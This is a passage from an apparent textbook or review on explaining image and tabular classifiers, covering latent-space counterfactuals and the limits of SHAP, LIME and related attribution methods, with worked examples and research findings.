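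Even a decoded image can be unrealistic. When Theobald and colleagues applied REVISE to handwritten digits, one search for a 1 ended in an arbitrary symbol that the classifier labeled a 1 with at least 99% probability. They attribute this to the structure of the VAE's latent space, where realistic images take up most of the space and unrealistic ones occupy very thin layers between classes. Inside such a layer, a pixel-trained classifier's probability for the target class can rise from near 0% to near 100%, so the search reaches its target and stops.

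Theobald and colleagues therefore train a group of classifiers on the latent codes, which makes the probabilities change more gradually. The resulting counterfactuals look better, but explain these new classifiers, so the method can't be used to audit a model that someone else has built.

### Animated X-rays

Cohen, Brooks and colleagues (2021), in *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift*, use a simpler search to explain classifiers of chest X-rays. REVISE recalculates the slope after every move, whereas their method calculates it once and follows a straight line:

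$$z_\lambda = z + \lambda\,\frac{\partial f(D(z))}{\partial z}, \qquad x'_\lambda = D(z_\lambda).$$

Here $D$ is the decoder and $\lambda$ is the position along the line. Positive values exaggerate the features that raise the prediction, and negative values remove them. The software decodes a series of positions, from one that lowers the prediction by 30% to one that raises it by 5%, and joins the images into a short animation. If the classifier has detected an enlarged heart, the viewer may see the heart shrink and grow.

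The method uses a plain autoencoder, which lacks a VAE's random sampling of codes and its penalty on how they are distributed. It is easier to train than a VAE, but it can't generate new X-rays from random codes, and a shifted code may not decode into a realistic image.

The researchers instead limited the size of the code, settling on 4,608 numbers. Larger codes produced scattered spots that didn't clearly change the disease. Smaller ones let the heart change size smoothly, but the smallest lost details such as the ribs.

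To compare the animations with attribution maps, Cohen and colleagues turned each animation into a map of the largest change at every pixel. They then measured how well the maps overlapped with areas that experts had marked, on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (a perfect match). The table gives the results for one classifier, along with its AUC, the probability that it scores a random X-ray with the condition above a random one without it. The three older methods, which include integrated gradients, all use the gradient of the classifier's output with respect to the pixel values.

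| Finding | AUC | Overlap, three older methods | Overlap, latent shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 0.90 | 0.27–0.35 | 0.33 |
| Fluid around the lungs | 0.87 | 0.11–0.15 | 0.16 |
| Lung opacity | 0.84 | 0.17–0.21 | 0.20 |
| Mass | 0.82 | 0.13–0.19 | 0.14 |
| Partly collapsed lung tissue (atelectasis) | 0.78 | 0.05–0.09 | 0.11 |
| Air around the lung (pneumothorax) | 0.78 | 0.01–0.03 | 0.02 |

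Latent shift did about as well as the older methods. A map can be correct and still have low overlap with the marked area, because the classifier may be using something outside that area. For pneumothorax, one radiologist suspected that the classifier sometimes responded to the chest tube, which doctors insert to treat the condition.

Two radiologists then reviewed 240 positive predictions, half of them false, once with the older maps and once with the latent-shift map and animation. They rated their confidence in each prediction from 1 to 5. With latent shift, their confidence in correct predictions rose by 0.15 points on average, a small but statistically significant increase. Their confidence in false predictions also rose, by 0.04 points, when it should have fallen, though this rise could be due to chance. Both radiologists preferred latent shift, but there is little sign that it helped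 them catch the classifier's mistakes.

### Latent factors that affect the classifier

REVISE and latent shift work with an autoencoder that knows nothing about the classifier. O'Shaughnessy, Canal and colleagues (2020), in *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers*, involve the classifier in the training. They divide the hidden variables into two groups, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and look for the decoder that maximises

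$$I(\alpha; Y) + \lambda\,\mathcal{D},$$

where $Y$ is the classifier's output. The term $\mathcal{D}$ is the usual VAE objective, which keeps the decoded images realistic. The mutual information $I(\alpha; Y)$ measures how much $\alpha$ reveals about the output. If the classifier answers yes and no equally often, it is 1 bit when $\alpha$ determines the answer and 0 when $\alpha$ is irrelevant. Training therefore moves everything that affects the classifier into $\alpha$ and leaves the rest of the variation to $\beta$.

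Because the hidden variables are assumed to be independent, fixing $\alpha$ by hand has the same effect on the outputs as observing it. Mutual information, which usually measures only correlation, therefore measures causal influence here. As in Janzing and colleagues' argument for marginal sampling, this influence is on the classifier's output, not on anything in the world.

One experiment explained a classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 8s, using one variable in $\alpha$ and seven in $\beta$. Changing $\alpha$ opened and closed the loops that distinguish the two digits, which changed the classifier's prediction. Changing the $\beta$ variables altered features such as slant and stroke thickness without affecting the prediction. LIME and Deep SHAP can't show this distinction, because the loops and stroke thickness involve the same pixels.

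A second test used pictures of T-shirts, dresses and coats. Giving an $\alpha$ variable a random value made the classifier much less accurate, but doing the same to a $\beta$ variable made almost no difference.

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues show how $\lambda$ affects the explanation, using a simple classifier that outputs yes only if two separate conditions hold. When $\lambda$ is small, both $\alpha$ variables move the input towards meeting both conditions at once, since that changes the output most. With a larger $\lambda$, each variable comes closer to representing a different condition. Unlike REVISE, this method needs a new VAE for each classifier.

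### Trees in the latent space

*Black Box Explanation by Learning Image Exemplars in the Latent Feature Space* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2020) combines an autoencoder with a local surrogate tree. Its method, ABELE, uses an adversarial autoencoder, which replaces the VAE's penalty with a third network, the discriminator. The discriminator learns to distinguish the encoder's codes from random draws, while the encoder learns to make them indistinguishable. ABELE explains one image in five steps.

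1. Encode the image. The researchers used 4 hidden variables for handwritten digits, 8 for clothing and 16 for small colour photographs.
2. Generate similar codes, some that lead to the same class and some that lead to others, and discard any that the discriminator considers unrealistic.
3. Decode them, label the resulting images with the black box and fit a decision tree to the codes.
4. Read off the rule that the original image satisfies, and find the rules for other classes that break the fewest of its conditions.
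5. Generate new codes that satisfy each rule and decode them into examples and counterexamples.

ABELE only needs to query the black box, so it also works with random forests. The user sees the images from the last step instead of the rules. For a handwritten 9, some examples looked very like a 4 but had a closed loop. In one counterexample the top of the loop was open, and the classifier labelled it a 4. These images show the boundary between the two digits more precisely than a highlighted patch would.

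ABELE's trees matched random forests more closely than LIME's linear models did. LIME was slightly more faithful to neural networks, although its fidelity varied more from image to image. ABELE's saliency maps, which show how the original differs from the examples, were also less sensitive to noise. The researchers did not test the explanations on people. Instead, they gave the examples to a simple program that gives a new image the label of the most similar example. With up to four examples, the program did better using ABELE's than using images that two other methods selected from the data. With more examples, it did better using those from one of the other methods.

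### Do latent variables match human concepts?

ABELE has to decode examples because a rule such as "the third hidden variable is above 0.7" means nothing to most readers. They could understand the rule if that variable stood for something recognisable. Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, call a representation disentangled when each hidden variable responds to one underlying factor, such as size or position, and hardly at all to the others.

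The β-VAE encourages this by multiplying the penalty in the VAE objective by a number $\beta$, usually greater than 1. Burgess and colleagues tested it on pictures of a blob that differed only in the blob's horizontal and vertical position. An ordinary VAE spread the position over four hidden variables, and a small change in one of them could make the blob jump. With $\beta = 150$, the VAE used two variables and the blob moved smoothly.

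*Disentangling by Factorising* (2018) shows that the average penalty is the sum of two parts, both of which a larger $\beta$ reduces. One part measures how far the codes as a whole are from the prior, in which the variables are independent, and reducing it helps disentanglement. The other is the information that the codes carry about the images, and reducing it makes the reconstructions worse.

There is also a theoretical limit. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that no method can guarantee disentanglement from unlabelled data alone, without further assumptions about the model and the data. Suppose one VAE describes abalones with two independent, normally distributed variables, $s$ for size and $h$ for shape. Another uses

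$$u = \frac{s + h}{\sqrt2}, \qquad v = \frac{s - h}{\sqrt2}.$$

These variables are also independent and normally distributed, but raising $u$ by 1 raises both size and shape by about 0.71. A suitable decoder generates the same abalones from them with the same probabilities, so we can't tell from abalone records, however many we collect, which VAE has the right variables.

This matters more for some explanations than for others. REVISE would find the same counterfactual with either VAE, because gradient descent follows the same path when the latent space is rotated. The theorem also covers more complicated transformations, which could alter the search. A tree that tests one variable at a time would have different rules in the two spaces, and labelling $u$ "size" would be wrong.

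Real data may have enough structure for disentanglement to work in practice, so Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models on seven sets of mostly artificial images. The choice of objective explained 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores. The objective and the strength of its penalty together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed. The researchers found no reliable way to identify the good models without labels. Settings that worked well on one dataset matched or beat a randomly chosen model on another only 59% of the time.

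Later work has not solved this problem. *Beta-VAE Reproducibility* (2021) found that a model can score highly on disentanglement without looking disentangled to a person. *L-VAE* (2025) reports that values of $\beta$ below 1 sometimes work better than larger ones.

Supervision can help, as in *Learning Invariances for Interpretability using Supervised VAE* (Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez, 2020), which reserves some hidden variables for predicting the class and leaves the others free to represent style. This method trains the classifier and the VAE together, so it doesn't explain an existing model. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues explain an existing model by using its outputs as the supervision. This separates what the classifier uses from what it ignores, but a single variable in $\alpha$ may still combine several human concepts.

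### Details that the decoder cannot draw

A counterfactual can reveal only features that the decoder can reproduce. Burgess and colleagues gradually increased the amount of information that a simplified model could pass to its decoder, which had to reproduce pictures of small shapes that varied in position, size, outline and rotation. With the least information, the decoder reproduced only position, because a misplaced shape gets the most pixels wrong. As the information increased, it also reproduced size, then outline, then rotation. If a classifier sorted these pictures by outline, counterfactuals from an autoencoder that reproduced only position and size could not reveal that.

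The same problem affects real images. Cohen and colleagues ran their classifiers on X-rays that the autoencoder had encoded and decoded without any shift. The predicted probability fell by an average of 0.12 for X-rays with the condition and 0.04 for those without it. For one classifier of fluid around the lungs, the average prediction for positive cases fell from 0.54 to 0.32. The autoencoder had already removed something the classifier relied on before the search began, so no animation could show it. A VAE might also smooth away the faint watermark that Clark and colleagues added to their pictures of cats and dogs, so a search for shortcuts could miss it.

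Vercheval and Pižurica (2021), in *Hierarchical Variational Autoencoders for Visual Counterfactuals*, note that VAEs had until then produced counterfactuals only for low-resolution images. They used several layers of hidden variables, from coarse to fine, to draw sharper faces. The finer layers that sharpened the faces also tended to redraw the original, and changing only the target class changed the classifier's answer for 14% of faces. Making the finer layers depend less on the original raised this to 96% or more. Some of the counterfactuals also revealed that the classifier had a bias, associating smiling more with women.

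### Diffusion models

For photographs, newer generators have largely replaced VAEs. *Explaining Image Classifiers Using Contrastive Counterfactuals in Generative Latent Spaces* (Alipour, Lahiri et al., 2022) uses generative adversarial networks (GANs) because autoencoders tend to lose detail in complex images. Diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise step by step, have since become more common. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) describes VAEs and GANs as early methods and diffusion models as the standard, while *FiRe* (2026) calls diffusion a major direction.

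A typical diffusion method adds enough noise to a photograph to erase some of its details, then removes the noise while using the classifier's gradients to steer the image towards the target class. Latent diffusion models still use an autoencoder, adding and removing the noise in its compressed space. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (Luu, Le and colleagues, 2025) uses an attribution method to find the region that needs to change before applying such a model. *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (2026) combines diffusion with a disentangled autoencoder.

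Diffusion models can draw details that a VAE would blur, but a realistic picture may still misrepresent the classifier, because a generator that redraws erased details can add plausible ones that had no influence on the prediction. According to *FiRe*, one popular way to speed up the process can make the classifier's gradients unstable, and its changes are poorly confined to the relevant area. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) states that most evaluations of image counterfactuals have measured how small the change is and how good the picture looks. A method can do well on both and still change things that the classifier ignores.

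## What a feature's contribution does and does not tell you

SHAP and LIME both assign numbers to features, and people read several claims into those numbers. Suppose an explanation of a credit score gives income a contribution of +12. A reader might conclude any of the following.

- Share of the gap: income accounts for 12 of the points that separate this applicant's score from the baseline.
- Effect of a small change: the score would rise if the applicant's recorded income were slightly higher.
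- Use: the model's output depends on income.
- Effect in the world: the applicant would be more likely to repay if they earned more.

A model with a single feature is enough to separate the share of the gap from the effect of a small change.

### A negative share and a rising output

Suppose a model is $f(x) = x^2 - x$. In the baseline population, $x$ is −1 for 30% of people, 0 for 40% and 1 for 30%, so the mean of $x$ is 0, the mean of $x^2$ is 0.6, and the average output is 0.6. For a case with $x = 1$, the output is $1 - 1 = 0$. Because $x$ is the only feature, its SHAP value is the whole difference between this output and the average, $0 - 0.6 = -0.6$.

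The slope of the model is $2x - 1$, which is +1 at $x = 1$. Raising $x$ to 1.1 raises the output to 0.11, and lowering it to 0.9 lowers the output to −0.09. Someone who wanted a higher output and lowered $x$ because its SHAP value is negative would move in the wrong direction. The SHAP value is still correct as a share of the gap between this prediction and the average, because this case scores 0.6 less than average.

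LIME's result depends on the neighbourhood used for the fit. A straight line fitted to values placed symmetrically around $x = 1$ has a slope of +1, but a line fitted to the whole baseline population with equal weights has a slope of −1.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies a family of models that includes this one. If the model is $ax^2 - x$, the SHAP value at $x = 1$ is $0.4a - 1$ and the slope is $2a - 1$, so their signs differ when $a$ is between 0.5 and 2.5. If we draw $a$ from a standard normal distribution, this happens about 30% of the time.

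The table sets out what each tool can support.

| Claim | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the gap | Yes, for the chosen baseline, list of features and rule for dividing interactions | No, because the coefficients need not add up to the gap |
| Effect of a small change | Only with further knowledge of the model, for example that it is linear | Yes, if the neighbourhood is small and the line fits well there |
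| Use | An exact non-zero value with marginal sampling proves use, but a zero does not prove the opposite | A coefficient clearly larger than the sampling noise suggests use, but a zero may come from the penalty, the bins or the kernel width |
| Effect in the world | Only with causal knowledge from outside the model | Only with causal knowledge from outside the model |

The last claim needs outside knowledge because a model can learn patterns that aren't causal, such as the lower death rate among asthmatics in the pneumonia records. Causal Shapley values are one way to use that knowledge.

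### Adding a copy of a feature

A feature's share of the gap between a prediction and the average prediction depends on which other features the user includes. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar et al., 2020) considers a dataset that contains the same feature twice. Under conditional sampling, knowing either copy is as informative as knowing both, so adding the second copy can change the features' shares without changing any prediction.

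Their formulas give a striking result for the sickness score. With fever and cough as the only features and a healthy baseline, each has a share of 1 for the patient with both symptoms. Now suppose the records contain a second, identical cough column. Fever joins before both cough columns in a third of the orders, when it adds 5, and after at least one of them in the other two-thirds, when it subtracts 3. Its share is now

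$$\tfrac13 \times 5 + \tfrac23 \times (-3) = -\tfrac13.$$

Each cough column gets 7/6 and fever gets −1/3, so the three shares still add up to 2. Fever now lowers the score instead of raising it, only because the cough column was duplicated.

In practice the second column is more likely to be a close proxy than an exact copy. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a sensitive feature that matches a harmless-looking one perfectly. An auditor who includes both features in the explanation will report a different figure for the sensitive one than an auditor who includes it alone, although both are auditing the same function. Marginal sampling avoids this problem when the model ignores the extra column, but it runs the model on impossible records. Kumar and colleagues regard the choice as a catch-22 and advise against Shapley-based explanations except in narrow settings where the values have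 a clear interpretation.

### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the problem in the $x^2 - x$ example can arise at any input, for a large class of models. In their set-up, a user sees the attribution for one case and has to choose between two descriptions, such as "rises steadily" and "falls steadily", of how the output behaves as a feature moves up to a distance $\delta$ from its current value. The theorem has four premises.

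1. The attribution is complete, so the shares add up to the gap from the baseline, as Shapley's efficiency axiom requires.
2. The attribution is linear, in a weaker sense than Shapley's axiom. If the model is a sum of separate functions of one feature each, every feature gets the share it would get from its own function alone.
3. The class of possible models is rich. It includes models that behave in either of the two ways near the case and follow straight lines elsewhere. Neural networks made of ReLU units, a common type that computes piecewise linear functions, meet this condition if they are large enough.
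4. The baseline reaches beyond the neighbourhood. A single training example whose value for the feature lies more than $\delta$ away can be enough.

SHAP with marginal sampling satisfies the first two premises, as do integrated gradients. LIME does not.

Now take any rule for turning the attribution into an answer. Let $p$ be the lowest probability with which it answers "rises" across all the models that rise as described, and let $q$ be the lowest probability with which it answers "falls" across all those that fall. The theorem states that

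$$p + q \le 1.$$

No rule based on the attribution can guarantee better than $p = q = 1/2$, which a coin toss achieves without any information about the model.

The proof builds two models that differ near the case but have the same attribution. The table shows a version with one feature, a case at $x = 1$ and a fixed baseline at $x = 3$. Both models are linear between the points in the table.

| $x$ | Rising model | Falling model |
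|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 (the case) | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 (the baseline) | 1 | 1 |

The feature's share is the model's output at 1 minus its output at 3, which is 0 for both models. A rule that uses only this share must therefore give each answer with the same probability for both models. If it gives "rises" with probability 0.7, it gives "falls" with probability at most 0.3.

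The same argument works for any share, not only 0. If the rising model's output at $x = 3$ were −9 instead of 1, the share would be +10, and the model's behaviour near the case would be the same. The general proof also keeps the chosen behaviour near the case and attaches a straight line outside that region. Changing the line's slope changes the average output over the baseline, and by completeness this changes the share, so the slope can be chosen to give any share. The linearity premise allows the same construction for one feature of a model with many.

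A share of zero therefore doesn't prove that the output is insensitive to the feature. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a cancer-trial study that inferred from Shapley values near zero that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the hazard ratio, a measure of relative survival.

The gradient does not depend on a baseline, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it can always detect whether the output responds to a sufficiently small change. But knowing how the output responds to a tiny change may be useless. A random forest's output is constant except where it jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) uses the gradients of such functions as an example of a nontrivial explanation that gives no information about the model. LIME can be more informative about a forest because its perturbations can be large enough to cross the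 jumps.

### Tests on trained networks

The theorem concerns every model in a class, but training might produce only the well-behaved ones, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested the methods on eight standard datasets. Five were tables (wine, credit approval, chess endings, bacterial proteins and abalone) and three were sets of small images. For each dataset they trained ten neural networks that differed only in their random seeds, and explained 20 test inputs from each.

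One task was to tell whether raising or lowering a feature gave the higher average output, which matters to someone seeking a better decision. The other was to tell whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature, which matters to someone checking whether the model relies on shortcuts. To find the right answers, they made 20 copies of each input and moved one feature by up to 10% of its range in either direction.

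SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost all the experiments. LIME, plain gradients and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over slightly altered inputs) did much better on some tabular datasets, but every method was close to chance on images.

SHAP did poorly on the task about direction partly because of how the researchers read its values. They took a higher SHAP value as stronger evidence that raising the feature would raise the output. That reading fails even for the linear lending model described earlier, which adds 2 points for each year in a job. An applicant with three years fewer than average gets a SHAP value of −6 for that feature, although another year would add 2 points. Dividing the value by the applicant's difference from the average gives the correct slope, but the researchers did not do this. The theorem also covers corrected readings, so they offer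 no guarantee for rich models. The experiments do not show how well a corrected reading would work on trained networks.

The LIME results also need careful interpretation. The researchers fitted a penalised linear model to small random changes in the raw features, without the bins that LIME's public software uses for tabular data. For images, they tested individual pixels, while people normally use LIME to compare patches. A single pixel seldom has much effect on a good classifier, so the near-chance results on images don't show that LIME fails to find important patches.

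### Asking the model directly

The theorem is less limiting when the user knows more about the model. If the user knows that the model is linear, for example, the SHAP values and the baseline determine its slopes, except for features whose value is exactly average. The theorem also proves only that a misleading model exists. A particular trained model may not be misleading, but the attribution alone can't confirm that. The theorem covers only marginal sampling, though Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for conditional sampling.

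"Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution" recommends specifying the question and then testing the model directly. To find out whether a higher income would raise a loan score, a user can enter several higher incomes and look at the scores. The theorem doesn't apply here, because the user observes the model's behaviour near the case instead of a summary that mixes it with behaviour elsewhere.

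Testing a model directly can come with a guarantee if the user knows a limit on how fast the output can change. In one example, an auditor wants to know whether changing ten pixels of a watermark by up to 5% can change the output by more than 1%. About 20,000 randomly chosen queries would detect such a change more than 90% of the time and never raise a false alarm. By the same formula, a single pixel would need about five queries. The number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together, so this approach works best for narrow questions. Attributions can still help a user decide which questions to ask.

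### When a zero means that the model ignores a feature

Many scientists average the absolute SHAP values over a dataset and discard the features with the lowest averages. This can remove a feature that affects the model's output, even if the feature's SHAP value is zero for every record. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) gives an example with a two-feature model and data that lie on a ring. The SHAP value of one feature is zero at every point of the ring, yet the output there clearly varies with that feature.

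The construction relies on marginal sampling, which runs the model on points off the ring. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose the model's outputs at those points to cancel the feature's effect on the ring. The feature's SHAP values are not zero at the points off the ring.

This suggests a simple remedy, which is to shuffle each column of the data separately and calculate SHAP values for the shuffled rows. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that if a feature's SHAP value is zero for every row that shuffling could produce, the model does not depend on that feature for any of those rows, which include all the real records. A small average SHAP value likewise limits how much the predictions can change when the feature is dropped. The guarantee holds for Kernel SHAP even if its estimates of the true Shapley values are poor.

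This is a partial defence of SHAP. Averaging over shuffled rows protects users from dropping a feature that matters, but it may lead them to keep one that doesn't. Shuffled rows include impossible records, and a feature may have a high average because of its effect on those.

The opposite inference is safer, because marginal sampling gives exact non-zero values only to features that the model uses.

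### Irrelevant features with large shares

"The model uses this feature" can also be a claim about one prediction. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) defines this claim using logic. A set of features is sufficient if holding them at their current values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any one of its features would break the guarantee. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise.

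A feature can have the largest Shapley value in magnitude and still be irrelevant to the prediction. One example is a small decision tree with four yes-or-no features. It outputs 1 if feature 1 is 0 and exactly one of the other three features is 1, and it outputs 0 otherwise. When all four features are 0, the output is 0. Holding features 2, 3 and 4 at 0 guarantees this output, and no other minimal set of features does, so feature 1 is irrelevant. But if all 16 inputs are equally common, feature 1 has a Shapley value of 0.172, while each of the other three has −0.120.

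Feature 1's share still has a clear meaning. The average output is 3/16. Learning that feature 1 is 0 doubles it to 3/8, because the tree can output 1 only in that half of the inputs. The other three features then bring the output down to 0. Feature 1 therefore pushed the expected output up, although it played no part in guaranteeing the final answer. The tree does use feature 1, since changing the other features would have no effect if feature 1 were 1.

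A relevant feature can also have a share of zero. In *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) describe a model whose output equals feature 1 when feature 3 is 0 and feature 2 when feature 3 is 1. When all three features are 1, the shares of features 1, 2 and 3 are 0.125, 0.375 and 0. Feature 3 is still relevant, because holding features 2 and 3 at 1 is one way to guarantee the output.

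To see how common these conflicts are, Marques-Silva and Huang examined all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features. In 62% of them, an irrelevant feature had a larger share than a relevant one for at least one input. An irrelevant feature had the largest share in 1.9% of the functions, and in 0.16% of the combinations of function and input. These figures give every function equal weight, so they don't show how often the problem affects trained models. Huang and Marques-Silva later proved that functions in which an irrelevant feature has the largest share exist for any number of features from four up.

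Defenders of SHAP can reply that relevance and Shapley values measure different things, so a disagreement between them is not a fault. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023), a later paper in the series, argues that a measure that assigns zero to a crucial feature is bound to mislead people, whatever its technical meaning.

The reply is right about the mathematics, since the shares in the decision tree and the switch are correct as shares of the gap. But it doesn't justify the broader claims that researchers have made about these shares. For example, Marques-Silva and Huang quote a 2010 paper by Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko as saying that the contributions reflect any effect the features might have on the output, and the switch is a counterexample.

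### What Shapley values cannot distinguish

The switch gets a share of zero because its effects cancel in the average. *What Semivalues Cannot See* (Fried, 2026) works out how much information such averages lose. It covers all semivalues, which are the Shapley value and its relatives that weight coalition sizes differently.

Suppose a model has four yes-or-no features and a baseline of all zeros, and we add the term

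$$t(A - D)(B - C) = t\,(AB + CD - AC - BD).$$

When all four features are 1, the term is zero, so the prediction doesn't change. Each feature is in one positive pair and one negative pair, so its share doesn't change either. But if $t$ is 100, someone with only A and B scores 100 points more than before, and someone with only A and C scores 100 points less. Every semivalue for the original case stays the same, however large $t$ is.

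A game with $n$ players and an empty coalition worth 0 takes $2^n - 1$ numbers to describe. Fried proves that all the semivalues together determine only $n^2 - n + 1$ independent combinations of those numbers. With ten features as the players, that is 91 out of 1,023, and the Shapley values alone give ten. The loss matters less when interactions follow a simple pattern. By Fried's measure, where 1 means semivalues can capture everything in a game, classic applications such as sharing airport landing fees score between 0.90 and 1.00, while a random game scores 0.089. The Shapley value's good record in economics is therefore weak evidence that it will summarise a neural network well.

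### Interaction values

One repair is the table of SHAP interaction values described earlier, which covers pairs of features as well as single ones. For features $i$ and $j$ and a coalition $S$ that contains neither, the interaction is the value that the two add together beyond what each adds alone:

$$\Delta_{ij}(S) = v(S \cup \{i,j\}) - v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\}) + v(S).$$

The Shapley interaction index averages this over coalitions:

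$$I_{ij} = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M - |S| - 2)!}{(M-1)!}\,\Delta_{ij}(S).$$

For the sickness score, the only such coalition is the empty one, so the index is $2 - 5 - 5 + 0 = -8$, which matches the interaction in the model's formula.

For the case (1, 1, 1), the same calculation gives the switch an interaction of −0.25 with feature 1 and +0.25 with feature 2. The two cancel in the switch's Shapley value, but the table lists them separately, so a reader can see that the switch changes which feature the model relies on. The hidden term in the four-feature model also appears in the interaction values, which are $+t$ for the pairs AB and CD and $-t$ for AC and BD.

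Measuring interactions between pairs of features recovers only part of the information that single-feature contributions miss. Fried calculates that, for ten features, measuring every pair's interaction separately for each coalition size raises the total recovered from 91 to 336 of the 1,023 numbers. Recovering all of them requires groups of up to five features.

Adding interaction values to an explanation does not keep readers from confusing a feature's share of a prediction with the model's slope in that feature. The model $x^2 - x$ has only one feature, so it has no interactions, and its SHAP value is still −0.6. The models in the proof of the impossibility theorem are also sums of one-feature functions, so adding every possible interaction to the explanation would not distinguish them.

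### The least core

Another proposal keeps one number per feature but changes the rule for dividing the credit. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games*, attribute much of the trouble to Shapley's linearity axiom, which requires each player's share in the sum of two games to equal the sum of that player's shares in the two games. A random search instantly found two four-player games in which ranking the players by Shapley value gives the best possible order for adding them, measured by the total of the payoffs along the way. In the sum of the two games, the Shapley ranking gives the worst possible order.

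The least core replaces averaging with a condition about complaints. A coalition has a complaint if its members' shares add up to less than the coalition could earn alone, and the least core contains the divisions that make the largest complaint as small as possible. With $v(\varnothing) = 0$, it solves

$$\min_{x,\;\varepsilon \ge 0} \varepsilon \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i \in N} x_i = v(N), \qquad \sum_{i \in S} x_i \ge v(S) - \varepsilon \;\text{ for every } S.$$

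In the sickness score, each symptom alone is worth 5, but there are only 2 points to divide between them. Giving each symptom 1 point results in a complaint of 4 for each (5 minus 1), and any other division makes one complaint larger. The least core therefore gives the same result as SHAP here, but the two can differ when there are three or more features.

*Seeing Through Distractions* (Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera, 2026) compares the Shapley value with the least core on contextual distractors, which are parts of an image that lower a class's score when the rest of the image is visible. In the paper's experiments, the distractors raised the score when little else was visible. In one photograph of a stove, adding the fire to a largely visible image lowered the stove score from 9.00 to 7.80. The Shapley value still gave the fire a share of 3.60, because its average includes images in which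 most of the stove is missing. The least core gave it 0.85. For a flag on a flagpole, the Shapley value was 3.76 and the least core share was 1.77.

The researchers also trained a classifier on pictures of dogs, cats and birds after adding a red marker to every dog picture and 30% of the cat pictures. For most of the 100 cat pictures they examined, the Shapley value gave the marker more credit than the least core did. They chose the natural photographs for their distractors, so the results don't show how common distractors are. The least core still gave the fire and the flag positive shares of the credit, which a reader could mistake for evidence that removing them would lower the score.

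The least core is also harder to compute because it has a constraint for every coalition, so Nagarajan and colleagues used a sample of them. Many divisions may be equally good, and the user then needs another rule to choose one. Li and colleagues discuss the egalitarian least core, which picks the division with the smallest sum of squares. They prove that it violates the linearity axiom, but the impossibility theorem uses only the weaker form of linearity, so this violation isn't enough to escape it. When a model is a sum of one-feature functions, the only division that leaves no coalition with a complaint gives each feature its SHAP value. The feature would therefore still get a share of 0 in both the rising and falling models from the proof.

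## How explanations oversimplify the model

Every useful explanation is simpler than the model it describes. An explanation oversimplifies when it leaves out, without warning, behaviour that matters for the reader's question. The two-leaf tree for the sickness score, in which fever adds one point, is a fair summary for someone comparing average patients with and without a fever. But it misleads a doctor whose patient already has a cough, because a fever lowers that patient's score by three points. Reporting the tree's low $R^2$ would at least warn the doctor that the tree fits the model poorly.

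### Omission, averaging and substitution

Explanations can omit part of the model's behaviour. LIME does this when it reports five features out of a hundred, and so does a surrogate tree that stops after three levels. Heatmaps can do it less obviously. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) shows two heatmaps for one photograph of a dog. One marks the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other the evidence for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. The heatmaps show which parts of the picture affect the network but not how it uses them, and a user who sees only the map for the correct label can't tell that the map for a wrong label looks much the same.

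Averaging reduces an interaction between features to one number per feature. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a credit score in which the importance of salary depends on whether the client is young or old. Suppose each unit of salary above the average adds 3 points for a young client and 1 point for an old one, and half of the clients at every salary are young. For a young client who earns one unit more than average, SHAP with marginal sampling assigns 2.5 points to salary and 0.5 to age. These shares correctly add up to 3, but they make youth appear to be worth half a point. In the model, being young rather than old adds 2 points for this client, makes no difference for a client with an average salary, and subtracts 2 points for a client who earns one unit less than average.

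Substitution means presenting the explainer's own assumptions as the model's. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a score that predicts reoffending using a secret formula. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race, even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not depend on race, except through race's correlation with age and criminal history.

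A linear explanation can give weight to a feature that the model ignores. In an invented example, a model scores people by squaring their number of prior arrests, regardless of which group they belong to. The linear explanation doubles the number of arrests, subtracts 1, and adds 1 for anyone in group B.

| Group | Prior arrests | Model's score | Linear explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
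| B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 4 |

If the records contain only these three kinds of people, the explanation has perfect fidelity, yet it includes a group effect that the model doesn't have. The error would appear only for a new kind of person. For someone in group B with one arrest, the explanation gives 2 and the model gives 1.

These errors can all happen by accident, but *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (Galinkin, 2022) warns that someone can also build a model so that LIME and SHAP make it look harmless.

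### What fidelity scores miss

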